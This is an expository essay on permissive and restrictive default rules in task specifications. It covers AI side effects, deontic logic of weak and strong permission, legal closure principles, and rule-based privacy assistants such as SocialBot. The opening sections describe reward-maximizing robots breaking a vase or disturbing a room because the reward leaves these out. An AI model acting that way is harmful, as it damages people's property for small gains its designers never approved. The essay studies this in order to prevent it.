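# Permissive and Restrictive Defaults in Logical Task Specifications

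## Two ways to treat what a specification leaves out

A task specification formally states what an agent, such as a robot or a program acting on someone's behalf, must achieve and avoid. It can be a logical formula, a set of rules or a numerical reward. A specification is finite, but the things an agent could do in even one furnished room are practically endless, so most of them are left out. A default rule has to determine whether those actions are allowed. A permissive default allows anything the specification does not forbid, while a restrictive default forbids anything it does not explicitly allow.

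*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer left the vase out of the reward without ever deciding that breaking it was acceptable.

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalize every such disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls writing out all these constraints by hand "labor-intensive and brittle". The difficulty resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical account of an action must somehow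 cover everything the action leaves unchanged, such as the color of the walls when someone opens a door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that a designer who tries to specify everything an agent should leave alone needs a similar list.

### The box and the vase as a decision problem

Research on this problem mostly models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has four main parts. Each state specifies where the robot is, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. The actions are the moves the robot can make. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, sometimes at random with fixed probabilities, and the agent's job is to find the policy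 with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose the robot earns 50 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per step, the scale Leike and colleagues use for reaching a goal in their test environments. The straight line through the vase takes four steps and scores 46 points, while a detour takes six steps and scores 44. The best policy therefore breaks the vase to gain two points, even though the vase's condition is part of the state and the transitions correctly predict that it will break. A 10-point penalty for breaking the vase would lower the straight line's score to 36 and make the detour the better choice.

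In a reward function, then, the permissive default gives zero reward to whatever the specification leaves out. This makes permission riskier for an optimizing agent than for a person. A person who is allowed to step on a flower bed usually doesn't bother, but an agent that maximizes reward will take any unpenalized action that saves a step. Amodei and colleagues warn of major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

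Leike and colleagues built environments to measure this gap between the stated reward and the designer's wishes. Each is a gridworld, a small room divided into cells, with a reward that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. In one room, a movable box blocks the way to the goal. The reward covers only reaching the goal. The performance function also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent cannot then return it to its starting place. Across the rooms where the two functions differ, A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms that were recent in 2017, learned to collect the reward quite well but did poorly on the performance function. This was expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for going beyond the reward it received.

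The problem in these cases is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. Side effects vary a good deal in seriousness. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a robot pushing a box over a rug may merely dirty it. Some side effects are unavoidable. The delivery robot in artint.info's *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, should not run over cats, but outdoors it may be unable to avoid ants. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb a state of affairs that may reflect what people want, but see no reason to avoid one that everyone likes. A change must also be caused by the agent to count as a side effect. If the vase would have fallen with the robot standing idle, Krakovna and colleagues would not count the breakage against the robot.

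### The two defaults as sets

Let *A* be the set of all actions open to the agent. A specification may contain a list *F* of forbidden actions and a list *P* of permitted ones, with no action on both. The two defaults are then:

- permissive: allowed = *A* minus *F*
- restrictive: allowed = *P*

The unlisted actions form a set *U*. The permissive default allows *P* and *U*, while the restrictive default allows only *P*, so they differ only on *U*. If a designer could list every action, the choice of default would make no difference. Each default also makes one list redundant, because actions in *P* would be allowed under the permissive default even if they were unlisted, and actions in *F* would likewise be forbidden under the restrictive default. Philosophers of law call permission by default "weak" and expressly granted permission "strong".

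If someone carries an aquarium into the room or fits the robot with a second arm, *A* gains new members that nobody has classified. The permissive default allows all of them immediately, while the restrictive default allows each one only after someone adds it to *P*.

Suppose the designer of the box-moving robot has written two entries, one permitting the robot to push the box over bare floor and one forbidding it to bump into a person. The robot can also take three other actions, which the designer has not thought about.

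| Action | Entry in the specification | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box over bare floor | Permitted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bump into a person | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Knock over the vase | None | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Push the box across the rug | None | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Slide a chair aside | None | Allowed | Forbidden |

Suppose the four-step route goes through the vase, the six-step detour crosses the rug, an eight-step route requires moving the chair, and a twelve-step route stays on bare floor. A robot with the permissive default takes the four-step route and breaks the vase, while one with the restrictive default takes the twelve-step route and disturbs nothing. If a bookcase blocks the bare-floor route, the permissive robot still takes the four-step route. The restrictive robot has no allowed way to deliver the box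 and stops, even though its designer would gladly have let it move the chair.

Both robots have the same two entries in their specification and differ only in how they treat the three actions it leaves out. Neither default depends on whether an action is harmful. Each gives the vase and the chair the same status because both are missing from the lists.

Some specifications state their default openly, but they don't have to. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy language for AI agents in which the policy writer sets the default on a separate line. In the paper's examples, that line denies whatever the policy does not explicitly permit.

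### Lists of actions, of changes and of outcomes

The table uses the word "actions" loosely. "Knock over the vase" describes what happens to the vase, and the robot's motors have no such command. In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, the agent has four actions: left, right, up and down. Forbidding "right" would save a vase standing to the agent's right, but it would also prevent the agent from moving right anywhere else. A list can cover actions, changes to the world or whole outcomes, and the same default has different effects in each case.

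Lists of actions are the easiest to enforce, because a program can check a request before anything happens, without predicting the consequences. They work best where an action's name indicates most of what the action will do. Joshi and colleagues reduce each request by a software agent to a subject, an action and a resource, so a rule can forbid any agent to delete a user record. The name of a robot action such as "move forward" doesn't indicate what will happen when the robot moves.

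A list of changes compares the state before with the state after, such as a whole vase with a broken one, regardless of which movement caused the change. The agent then needs a way to tell which changes are its own. Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing any distance between the present state and the initial one, but reject the idea because the agent would then resist every change, including those that other people make. Their improved version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future if the agent stayed passive. Passive behavior must be defined carefully, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while it holds a heavy box may drop it. The comparison also depends on how the designer describes the state. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the description records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

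A list of outcomes is coarser, covering either the state in which the agent leaves the world or the complete course of a run. For example, the hidden score in the gridworld with the movable box depends on where the box comes to rest. If a robot lifts the vase, passes and puts it back, a list of changes applies to both the lifting and the replacing, but a list of final states applies to neither because the vase ends up where it started.

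Whether a specification permits a behavior can depend on whether it covers actions, direct changes or outcomes, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. An agent opens the door of a house and leaves for the store, and the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. Almost any designer would permit opening the door and walking to the store, and the only change the agent makes directly is opening the door. A designer who had listed permitted actions or permitted direct changes would have allowed every step. The broken vase appears only in the outcome, or in a forecast that includes the effect of wind through the open door.

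A designer can also set separate defaults for actions and changes. For example, a robot might be allowed to make any movement as long as nothing changes except the position of the box. This is permissive about actions but restrictive about changes, which is roughly what whitelisting algorithms for side effects aim for.

### Both defaults in ordinary law

Both defaults have long existed in law. "Everything which is not forbidden is allowed" is an old legal maxim, and its converse, that everything not allowed is forbidden, has long applied to bodies whose powers come from a statute. The English judge Sir John Laws stated both principles in a 1994 case about stag hunting. Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, recounts that Somerset County Council had voted by 26 to 22 to ban hunting on land it owned, because a majority of councillors found it morally repugnant. Laws quashed the ban because the council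 held the land under a statute that allowed it to act for "the benefit, improvement or development" of its area, and the councillors' moral views about hunting did not fall within that purpose.

Mortimer (2012), in *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?*, quotes the central passage. For private persons, Laws said, the rule is that you "may do anything you choose which the law does ...", with no need to search the law books for a justification. For public bodies the rule is the opposite, and any action they take "must be justified by positive law". The case also bears on what a list contains, because the statute authorized action for a purpose, so the same ban could be lawful or unlawful depending on the council's reason for it. The council could have banned the hunt had it reasonably concluded that a ban was the best means of managing the deer.

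Lawyers disagree about how far this contrast applies. In *Malone*, a 1979 case about police wiretapping, Sir Robert Megarry held that the tapping was lawful because nothing made it unlawful, which gave the police the same default as a citizen. Mortimer takes the same view of central government and the police in New Zealand, as long as they do not infringe anyone's legal rights. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, in *The pre-emption of Parliament*, accepted that the Crown is in a different position from statutory bodies such as councils, but rejected the idea that ministers can do whatever a private individual can.

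Parliament has since changed the default for English councils. Section 1 of the *Localism Act 2011*, in force since February 2012, gives a local authority "power to do anything that individuals generally may do", and amendments in 2026 extended that power to further bodies, including the English National Park authorities. Express statutory prohibitions still bind councils, as the Act's explanatory notes make clear. Parliament replaced the rule for activities that the lists left out, so it did not have to draw up a longer list of permitted ones.

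## The deontic closure principle in law and logic

The *Localism Act* enacted a rule that made unlisted activities lawful for English councils. Many legal theorists have thought such a rule unnecessary, because they held that whatever a system of norms does not forbid is logically permitted. This is the deontic closure principle ("deontic" means concerning duties and permissions). If they were right, any legal code or task specification would either forbid or permit every action, and anyone who wrote a list of prohibitions would permit everything else.

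### Weak and strong permission

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of modern deontic logic, raised the underlying issue in *Norm and Action* (1963). In the chapter *The Analysis of Norms*, he treated "ought" and "must not" as interdefinable, since a prohibition on opening a window is the same as a duty not to open it. He left open whether "may" and "must not" are also interdefinable, and gave permission its own symbol.

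Von Wright also distinguished two senses of permission. An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if the authority behind the norms has considered it and granted permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a building site whose sign admits only authorized personnel. The authorized workers' permission is an exception to a general prohibition, so it cannot be the mere absence of a prohibition.

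Navarro (2019), in *Tipos de permisos y discreción judicial*, states the two senses formally. Let α be a set of norms and Cn(α) everything that follows from it. Then:

- *p* is weakly permitted in α if the norm "*p* is forbidden" is not in Cn(α)
- *p* is strongly permitted in α if the norm "*p* is permitted" is in Cn(α)

On these definitions, an action can have either kind of permission without the other. Breaking the vase is weakly permitted in the box-moving robot's specification, but no entry permits it. The reverse happens when a system both permits and forbids the same action. *Two adaptive logics of norm-propositions* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2013) quotes the Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, who thought it unsurprising that a civil code of four to six thousand provisions, all enacted at once, would contain some contradictions.

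| | A norm permits the action | No norm permits the action |
|---|---|---|
| No norm forbids it | Weakly and strongly permitted | Only weakly permitted (a gap) |
| A norm forbids it | Only strongly permitted (a conflict) | Forbidden, and permitted in neither sense |

The two kinds of permission coincide if a system has no gaps and no conflicts. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, credits Alchourrón with the first proof of this.

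### Alchourrón and Bulygin's dilemma

In *Normative Systems* (1971), Alchourrón and Bulygin attacked the argument that every legal system must be complete because it permits whatever it does not forbid. *Interdefinability of Deontic Modalities in Non-Closed Normative Systems* (Ogleznev, 2025) quotes their version of the principle, which states that, for all systems, actions and cases, a system permits an action in a given case if it does not forbid that action in that case.

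Their argument begins with the difference between a norm and a statement about norms. Ogleznev illustrates it with the sentence "Smoking on university grounds is forbidden." The university can use this sentence to lay down a rule, which people can obey or break but which is neither true nor false. A student can also use it to tell a visitor about the rule, and it is then a true or false statement that nobody can obey. The closure principle describes what systems contain, so it is a statement about norms, and "permitted" in it can have either the weak or the strong sense.

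With weak permission, the principle reduces to the claim that if no norm in α forbids *p*, then no norm in α forbids *p*. That is true of every system, even one with no norms, and it closes no gap. Applying it to the robot's specification shows only that the designer has not forbidden breaking the vase, which was already clear.

With strong permission, the principle becomes the claim that if no norm in α forbids *p*, then α contains a norm that permits *p*. This would close every gap, but it is a substantive claim about the contents of α, and it is false for many systems. For example, neither of the two entries in the robot's specification forbids or permits breaking the vase. The strong version holds only where the norms settle every action individually, or where one of them permits whatever the others do not forbid.

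The argument for necessary completeness therefore proves the weak version and then relies on the strong one. The same ambiguity affects the word "gap". Beirlaen and Straßer define a gap as an action that is neither forbidden nor strongly permitted. If the definition used weak permission instead, gaps could not exist, because every action is either forbidden or not. Bulygin concluded that the completeness of a legal system is an "empirical, contingent, question".

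The restrictive default, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", faces the same dilemma. Verenich (2017), in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, distinguishes weak prohibition, the absence of a norm allowing something, from strong prohibition, which a norm imposes. The default is trivially true if "forbidden" means weakly prohibited, but if it means strongly prohibited, its truth depends on which norms the system contains. Neither default follows from logic, so a designer who wants one has to adopt it.

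Some theorists doubt that strong permission adds anything where no prohibition existed before. Ricardo Guibourg and two co-authors argued that permissive norms are useful only in combination with prohibitions, a criticism Navarro's 2019 article discusses. Alchourrón and Bulygin largely conceded the practical point. A person who has always hunted and fished without regulation notices no change when an authority expressly permits both. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross attacked the notion of a permissive norm itself, and Monti's *Sin permiso* (2013) reconstructs his arguments.

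Express permission can still matter later because, as Governatori and colleagues point out, it can prevent future prohibitions from applying. Suppose the robot's designer adds a rule against damaging household objects. The rule covers the vase immediately, since no earlier entry mentions the vase. If the designer had expressly permitted breaking it, the new rule would conflict with the old permission, and someone would have to decide which one prevails.

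### Raz, Ruiz Manero and Bayón in defense of closure

Gaps matter in court because a judge who finds no applicable norm still has to decide the case. On Bulygin's view the judge then has discretion, and either ruling creates a norm. A ruling for the claimant imposes a new duty on the defendant, and a ruling for the defendant grants a new permission.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, disagreed in an essay published in 1979. Raz accepted that vague terms and unresolved conflicts between legal reasons leave some cases open, but denied that the mere absence of a rule does so. Navarro reconstructs the argument in terms of conclusive legal reasons, which settle what a person legally has to do. For Raz, an act is conclusively permitted when there is no conclusive legal reason against it. He also treats two statements as equivalent:

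- the law does not provide a conclusive reason for *p*
- according to the law, there is no conclusive reason for *p*

A genuine gap would be a case where the law neither provides a conclusive reason for *p* nor establishes that there is none. The equivalence makes such a case contradictory. Raz therefore calls closure rules "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules", since they are true because of what they mean and nobody has to enact them. If someone claims a right to another person's services and no law grants it, the claimant does not have that right, so Raz concludes that the judge must find for the other party.

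Navarro objects that a tautology cannot decide a lawsuit. The defendant gets no protection from the statement that an act is not forbidden if and only if it is not forbidden. A judge's duty to reject unsupported claims does not follow from the meaning of "permitted" either. It would need a source, such as a statute, and civil law does not generally provide one. Navarro cites the legal philosopher Arend Soeteman, who notes that in a civil dispute one party's right always implies the other's wrong. Soeteman sees no reason why a judge should have to refuse compensation for every wrong that no rule specifically forbade in advance.

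Raz's equivalence is more plausible if his statements describe what a person has legal reason to do, rather than which norms exist. Someone with no legal reason to avoid an act is legally free to do it, and a person deciding what to do may not need to know more. A judge needs to know more, because freedom to act doesn't settle who should be liable for the consequences.

The Spanish legal philosophers Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón defend closure by appealing to norms of adjudication, which govern how judges decide cases. According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems*, they hold that these norms are always complete, which makes it correct, in a derivative sense, to call the whole legal system complete. Ruiz Manero holds that judges must reject any claim without a legal basis, so they have no discretion when a norm for citizens is missing. He also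 considers whether a permission is weak or strong less important than whether it is protected, meaning that other norms forbid people to interfere with the permitted action.

*Mind the (Legal) Gap* disputes that norms of adjudication are necessarily complete. It argues that the opposite view confuses either norms with statements about norms, or regulative norms, which govern conduct, with constitutive norms, which define things such as a valid judgment. The objection looks sound, because a rule that judges must reject unsupported claims is itself a norm that a legal system may or may not contain. Navarro's 2019 article argues that Bulygin and Ruiz Manero are both too radical, and that they disagree less about permission than about how much discretion judges have.

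Ogleznev sides with Alchourrón and Bulygin, partly because in modern legal systems many rule-making bodies at different levels keep changing the norms. For example, a legal system may have no norm on whether courts can use AI to decide cases. That use remains unregulated until someone adopts a norm about it.

Ogleznev and Navarro disagree about which kind of permission a duty implies. Ogleznev holds that in a system with gaps, a duty to do something implies only weak permission to do it, because strong permission requires a norm that grants it. Navarro's 2019 article states that the duty implies strong permission but not weak permission, because a contradictory system might also forbid the action. On the definitions above, Navarro is right, since Cn(α) includes permissions that follow from duties. Under a restrictive default, if the duty to deliver the box did not count as permission to deliver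 it, the robot could not begin its task until someone added a separate entry permitting it.

### Nullum crimen sine lege

The best-known closure rule belongs to criminal law. *Nullum crimen sine lege* means "no crime without a law", and Beirlaen and Straßer express it as an implication from weak to strong permission:

¬O∼A ⊃ PA

O∼A means that some norm requires people not to do A, and PA means that some norm permits A. The formula therefore gives positive permission to every action that no norm forbids. As an axiom of logic, it would exclude gaps from all systems, so a logic meant to describe systems with gaps has to reject it. As a norm of one penal system, it only adds a general permission to that system.

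The rule that all unlisted conduct is permitted applies only in penal law. Someone who carelessly breaks a neighbor's vase has often committed no crime, but the neighbor may still be able to sue for the cost. A civil judge who applied the rule would have to decide every such dispute against the person who suffered the loss.

Some authorities adopt a broader rule. Navarro cites Article 19 of the Argentine constitution, which he describes as explicitly permitting everything not expressly prohibited. A system has such a rule only if someone has adopted it, but readers of a list of prohibitions may assume one anyway. Researchers have tested this tendency in experiments.

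### Segerberg's algebra of actions

The philosopher Krister Segerberg developed a deontic action logic in which gaps and closure have an exact form. Castro, Cassano and colleagues (2019), in *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning*, set it out. The events that can result from actions form a Boolean algebra, a structure with the same laws as sets under union, intersection and complement. It has the following elements:

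- *a* ⊔ *b* is a free choice between *a* and *b*
- *a* ⊓ *b* is doing *a* and *b* together
- the complement of *a* is any action other than *a*
- 0 is the impossible action, and 1 is the universal action, which covers every event

We can picture each action as the set of all the ways to carry it out. A choice between two actions is then the union of their sets, doing both is the intersection, and the impossible action is the empty set.

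The permitted actions form a set P and the forbidden actions a set F. Each set is an ideal, which means that it meets two conditions. If it contains *a* and *b*, it also contains *a* ⊔ *b*. If it contains *a*, it also contains *a* ⊓ *c* for every action *c*. The ideals P and F share only the impossible action. Three axioms express this, with P(*a*) for "*a* is permitted" and F(*a*) for "*a* is forbidden":

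1. P(*a* ⊔ *b*) ↔ P(*a*) ∧ P(*b*)
2. F(*a* ⊔ *b*) ↔ F(*a*) ∧ F(*b*)
3. P(*a*) ∧ F(*a*) ↔ *a* = 0

In this logic, an action is permitted only if every way of doing it is permitted. Suppose a designer permits the robot to push the box and forbids it to bump into a person. Pushing the box while bumping into someone then belongs to both ideals, so by axiom 3 it must be impossible. If the robot can do both at once, the two entries are inconsistent, and the designer should have permitted only pushing the box without bumping into anyone.

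### Closure over atoms

None of the axioms requires an action to be in P or F, so Segerberg's logic allows gaps. Requiring every action to be in one or the other would go too far. Suppose *a* is permitted, *b* is forbidden, and both are possible. If the choice "*a* or *b*", written *a* ⊔ *b*, were permitted, axiom 1 would make *b* permitted, and since *b* is also forbidden, axiom 3 would make it impossible. If *a* ⊔ *b* were forbidden, axiom 2 would make *a* forbidden, and axiom 3 would make *a* impossible. Both results contradict the assumption that *a* and *b* are possible, so *a* ⊔ *b* is in neither ideal. This gap is not a designer's oversight, because the choice includes both a permitted event and a forbidden one, and neither status fits all of it.

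Closure can apply to atoms, the smallest possible events, without contradiction. An atom cannot be divided into more specific events, so it never mixes permitted and forbidden ones. The closure principle then requires every atom to be in P or F.

If the five rows of the robot's table in the previous section are separate atoms, they give 2⁵ = 32 actions, counting every choice among them and the impossible action. The designer's two entries give a status to only three of these: the permitted push, the forbidden collision with a person, and the impossible action, which is in both ideals. The permissive default adds the vase, the rug and the chair to P. P then contains 16 actions and F contains two. They share the impossible action, so 17 actions have a status. Each of the remaining 15 is a choice between the forbidden collision and at least one permitted event. The restrictive default also gives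 17 actions a status, but with 16 in F and two in P.

Both results satisfy closure over atoms, even though the maxim "what is not forbidden is permitted" describes only the permissive one. The formula P(*a*) ∨ F(*a*) requires each atom to be permitted or forbidden but does not determine which. There are 2³ = 8 ways to assign statuses to the three unlisted atoms. Two are the uniform defaults, and the other six are mixtures, such as forbidding the robot to break the vase while permitting it to cross the rug and move the chair. The designer would probably have chosen a mixture. If the specification has no entries, the permissive default permits everything, which Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2025) call deontic heaven in *Deontic Action Logics*, and the restrictive default produces deontic hell, where everything is forbidden.

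Areces and colleagues also describe systems that impose closure at different levels. Their DAL(1) requires every basic action, one with its own name in the language, to be permitted or forbidden. DAL(4) requires this of every atom, where an atom specifies for each basic action whether the agent does it. If the only basic actions are "push the box" and "bump into a person", there are four atoms: doing both, only pushing, only bumping, and doing neither. Suppose the designer forbids the two atoms with a collision and permits the other two. This satisfies DAL(4) but not DAL(1), because the robot can push the box with or without hitting someone, so "push the box" is neither permitted nor forbidden. As long as collisions are forbidden but remain possible during pushing, the designer can satisfy DAL(1) only by forbidding the robot to push the box at all.

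Closure over atoms requires a finite vocabulary. With infinitely many basic actions, any event can be divided further by asking whether the agent also does something else, so there are no atoms. *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) identifies this as the reason Segerberg's original logic cannot express the closure principle. DAL(4) avoids the problem by assuming a finite list of basic actions.

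Closure covers only the distinctions that a finite vocabulary can express. If "break the vase" is not a basic action, the permitted atom "push the box without bumping into anyone" includes pushing it through the vase. Adding the missing term divides that atom in two, and because P is an ideal, both halves remain permitted. A restrictive default would not prevent this, because the designer has listed the action in terms too coarse to exclude breaking the vase. Castro and colleagues treat closure as a tentative assumption that further norms can override, which makes it easier to revise.

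### Closure when norms conflict

A closure principle permits whatever a system does not forbid, but conflicting norms can make it unclear whether an action is forbidden. Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, consider a case in which one norm requires an action, another forbids it, and nothing determines which is stronger. A skeptical reasoner accepts neither the duty nor the prohibition. But if a further norm applies only when the action is permitted, the reasoner still has to determine whether it is.

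An example from Governatori and colleagues has this form. One rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. Suppose the park also has a speed limit for all vehicles that are permitted to enter. Whether the limit applies to an ambulance depends on which of three conclusions a reasoner draws:

- entering and staying out are both permitted
- neither is permitted
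- the status of both remains undetermined

Governatori and Mullins argue that entering and staying out are both permitted. If neither were, the driver would break the law either way, and they reject this because real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts. They also reject leaving the matter undetermined, because a judge has to decide whether the further norm applies and generally cannot refuse to rule. On their account, each norm works as an exception to the other, so the driver is neither required to enter nor forbidden to.

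Sometimes the reasoner also has to know which kind of permission applies. Governatori and Mullins imagine an Italian tax law with three sections. Section 1 taxes the worldwide income of anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a 12-month period. Section 2 exempts citizens of countries with a tax treaty who remain fiscally resident there. Under Section 3, anyone who is exempt for another reason and chooses not to pay in Italy must declare where they do pay. Someone who stays for 100 days is exempt only because Section 1 does not apply. That permission is weak, so Section 3 requires a declaration. Someone exempt under Section 2 has strong permission and does not have to declare.

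Formal systems differ on which kind of permission a conflict produces. For Governatori and colleagues, the ambulance's permission to enter is weak, because a skeptical reasoner cannot derive the prohibition. Beirlaen and Straßer's logic retains both duties and derives a positive permission from each, so entering and staying out are both strongly permitted. Neither is weakly permitted, because there is a norm against each. Under both accounts, the driver may enter or stay out, but a rule like Section 3 would apply under only one of them.

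Under the solution that Governatori and Mullins prefer, two strict norms together can leave more freedom than either would alone. If one rule required the robot to cross the rug and another forbade it, the robot could do whichever earned more reward. Their argument against leaving the matter undetermined depends on a judge's duty to reach a decision. A robot without such a duty could stop and ask its designer which rule takes priority.

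## Giving an agent a default for unmentioned actions

A designer who adopts a closure principle still has to turn it into a rule that a program can run. Ordinary deduction cannot supply that rule, because a deductive conclusion still follows after more premises are added, while a default conclusion may have to be withdrawn. For example, a robot may conclude that it can move a chair because nothing forbids it, but it must drop that conclusion once its designer forbids moving furniture.

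### Defaults that give way to new norms

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, allows such retractions. Its simplest form, the normal default, lets a reasoner that has established one statement conclude another, provided the conclusion is consistent with everything else it accepts. Castro and colleagues added normal defaults to Segerberg's algebra of actions. They write P(α/β) for "if α is permitted, β is permitted by default" and F(α/β) for "if α is prohibited, β is prohibited by default".

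Their example is a self-driving car that is permitted to drive on the road and, by default, to overtake wherever it is permitted to drive. Since nothing it knows contradicts this, the car concludes that it may overtake. Roadworks then add the norm that overtaking is not permitted. The default conclusion is now inconsistent with the norms, so the car withdraws it but keeps its permission to drive.

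The new norm in this example denies a permission without imposing a prohibition, so after the roadworks, overtaking is neither permitted nor forbidden. Under the consistency check, an action therefore becomes permitted by default only if it includes nothing forbidden and nothing that the norms declare not permitted.

A designer can also write an unconditional default in this notation. The impossible action, 0, is always permitted, so P(0/β) makes β permitted unless something contradicts it. For the box-moving robot, three such defaults would cover breaking the vase, crossing the rug and sliding the chair. If the designer later forbade breaking the vase, the first default would stop applying and the other two would still apply. Replacing P with F in all three gives the restrictive default.

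If an action has both a permissive and a restrictive default, the norms support two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which the action is permitted and one in which it is forbidden. Castro and colleagues accept a conclusion if it holds in at least one such set, so a reasoner could derive either status, though never both in a single proof. They proved that their proof system is complete for both kinds of default, but left implementing it in software to future work.

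### Negation as failure

Logic programs commonly use a more direct test, negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it from its rules. A traveler reasons the same way when they find no 3 a.m. train on a timetable and conclude that there isn't one. This inference is safe only if the timetable is complete.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, wrote both defaults as rules of this kind. They imagine a user, Karli, who tells an assistant over the years what it may do with her medical records. The program stores each statement as a norm with a behavior, a context in which it applies, and a status. Norms only restrict the assistant's plans and never start one, so the program treats "you must share this" and "you may share this" alike as permissions. The two defaults are:

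- Prohibitive Closure: if the program cannot prove that Karli considers an act permissible, it assumes that she considers it impermissible.
- Permissive Closure: if the program cannot prove that Karli considers an act impermissible, it assumes that she considers it permissible.

Under Prohibitive Closure, the program searches for a permission that covers the act, applies in the current context and has not been overridden by a prohibition. Under Permissive Closure, it searches for a prohibition in the same way. If Karli has said nothing, both searches fail, so the assistant must not share her records under Prohibitive Closure but may share them under Permissive Closure.

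A program cannot sensibly contain both the permissive and the restrictive rule. For an act that no norm covers, each rule would apply only if the other failed. The act could then consistently be either permitted or forbidden, and a simple proof search would alternate between the two rules forever.

The table applies both closures to statements like Karli's.

| What Karli has said | Request | Prohibitive Closure | Permissive Closure |
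|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tell her husband her prescriptions | Refuse | Share |
| Her husband may know her prescriptions | Tell her husband her prescriptions | Share | Share |
| Her husband may know her prescriptions | Tell her husband her health conditions | Refuse | Share |
| Nobody may see her medical records | Tell her husband her prescriptions | Refuse | Refuse |
| Nobody may see her medical records; later, her husband may know her prescriptions | Tell her husband her prescriptions | Share | Share |
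| The same two statements | Tell her mother her prescriptions | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same two statements | Tell her husband her favorite drink | Refuse | Share |

Olson and colleagues prove their theorems for Prohibitive Closure and state that these also hold for Permissive Closure, except when the user has stated no norms. But the two closures can give different answers even when the user has stated norms. In the third row, Karli has stated a norm, but it does not cover her health conditions, so the default determines the answer. Once she has closed her medical records to everyone, a norm covers every medical request and both closures give the same answers to those requests, though they still give different answers about her favorite drink.

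Negation as failure also depends on the program's background knowledge. To apply a norm about medical records to a prescription, the program needs the fact that prescriptions are medical records. Without that fact, a program under Permissive Closure finds no prohibition and shares the prescription. Under Prohibitive Closure, a missing fact usually leads to a refusal. But if Karli has said that her husband may know everything except her medical records, a program that doesn't classify prescriptions as medical records will apply the general permission and share the prescription with him.

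### Why the exception rules are not mirror images

Each closure needs exceptions, because people revise what they have said. One might expect the two sets to be identical with "permission" and "prohibition" exchanged, but they are not. Under Prohibitive Closure, either of two things cancels a permission:

- a later prohibition that is at least as broad as the permission
- an earlier or later prohibition that covers the act in question but is not at least as broad as the permission

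Under Permissive Closure, only a later permission that falls entirely within a prohibition can override it.

Suppose Karli forbids the assistant to tell her husband her prescriptions and later says that it may share her medical records. If Permissive Closure had a version of the first exception with permission and prohibition swapped, the later and broader permission would cancel the prohibition, and her husband would learn her prescriptions. Olson and colleagues instead keep the specific prohibition in force, whichever statement came first. Their rules favor prohibitions under both closures, so when exactly one permission and one prohibition cover an act, both closures give the same answer.

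This agreement can fail when several norms overlap. Suppose Karli forbids the assistant from sharing her prescriptions with anyone, and from telling her husband about her health. Later she permits it to share her allergy prescriptions with anyone, and to tell her husband about her allergies. May the assistant tell him about an allergy prescription?

Under Prohibitive Closure the agent may not act, because it needs a single permission that survives both prohibitions. The permission for allergy prescriptions conflicts with the rule about her husband, and the permission about her husband conflicts with the rule about prescriptions. Under Permissive Closure the agent may act, because a different permission overrides each prohibition. The choice of default can change the answer even when four norms apply to the act.

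### Choosing by sensitivity, and the SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues advise choosing the closure according to how sensitive the act is. They consider Prohibitive Closure more reasonable for sharing certain personal information, and Permissive Closure for simple acts such as walking or sitting. This avoids the worst results of using one default for every act, but someone must first label the sensitive acts. Nobody can label an act they haven't foreseen, so the program still needs a default for unlabeled acts.

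They tested Prohibitive Closure in SocialBot, a chat agent that people can use through Microsoft Teams. Users tell SocialBot what they like or dislike, state who may know it, and ask about other users. Before SocialBot reveals a preference, its plan checks three things:

1. Someone has asked about the preference.
2. The owner has told SocialBot about it.
3. SocialBot can prove that the owner considers sharing it with this person permissible.

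If the second check fails, SocialBot replies that it doesn't know, and if the third fails, it replies that it can't say. The other user can therefore infer from a refusal that the owner has stated a preference. The default governs sharing a preference, but SocialBot doesn't check whether it may reveal that one exists. More generally, Prohibitive Closure restricts only the plans in which a programmer has included the check. A plan without the check runs regardless of what the user has said, so an agent can have a restrictive default for sharing information and a permissive one for everything else.

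The test set contained 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering different types of conflict between norms. In each, a user states two preferences and two norms, and then a second user asks a question. In one dialogue, a user called Plato says he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is a refusal, because the permission about juice only partly overlaps with the prohibition.

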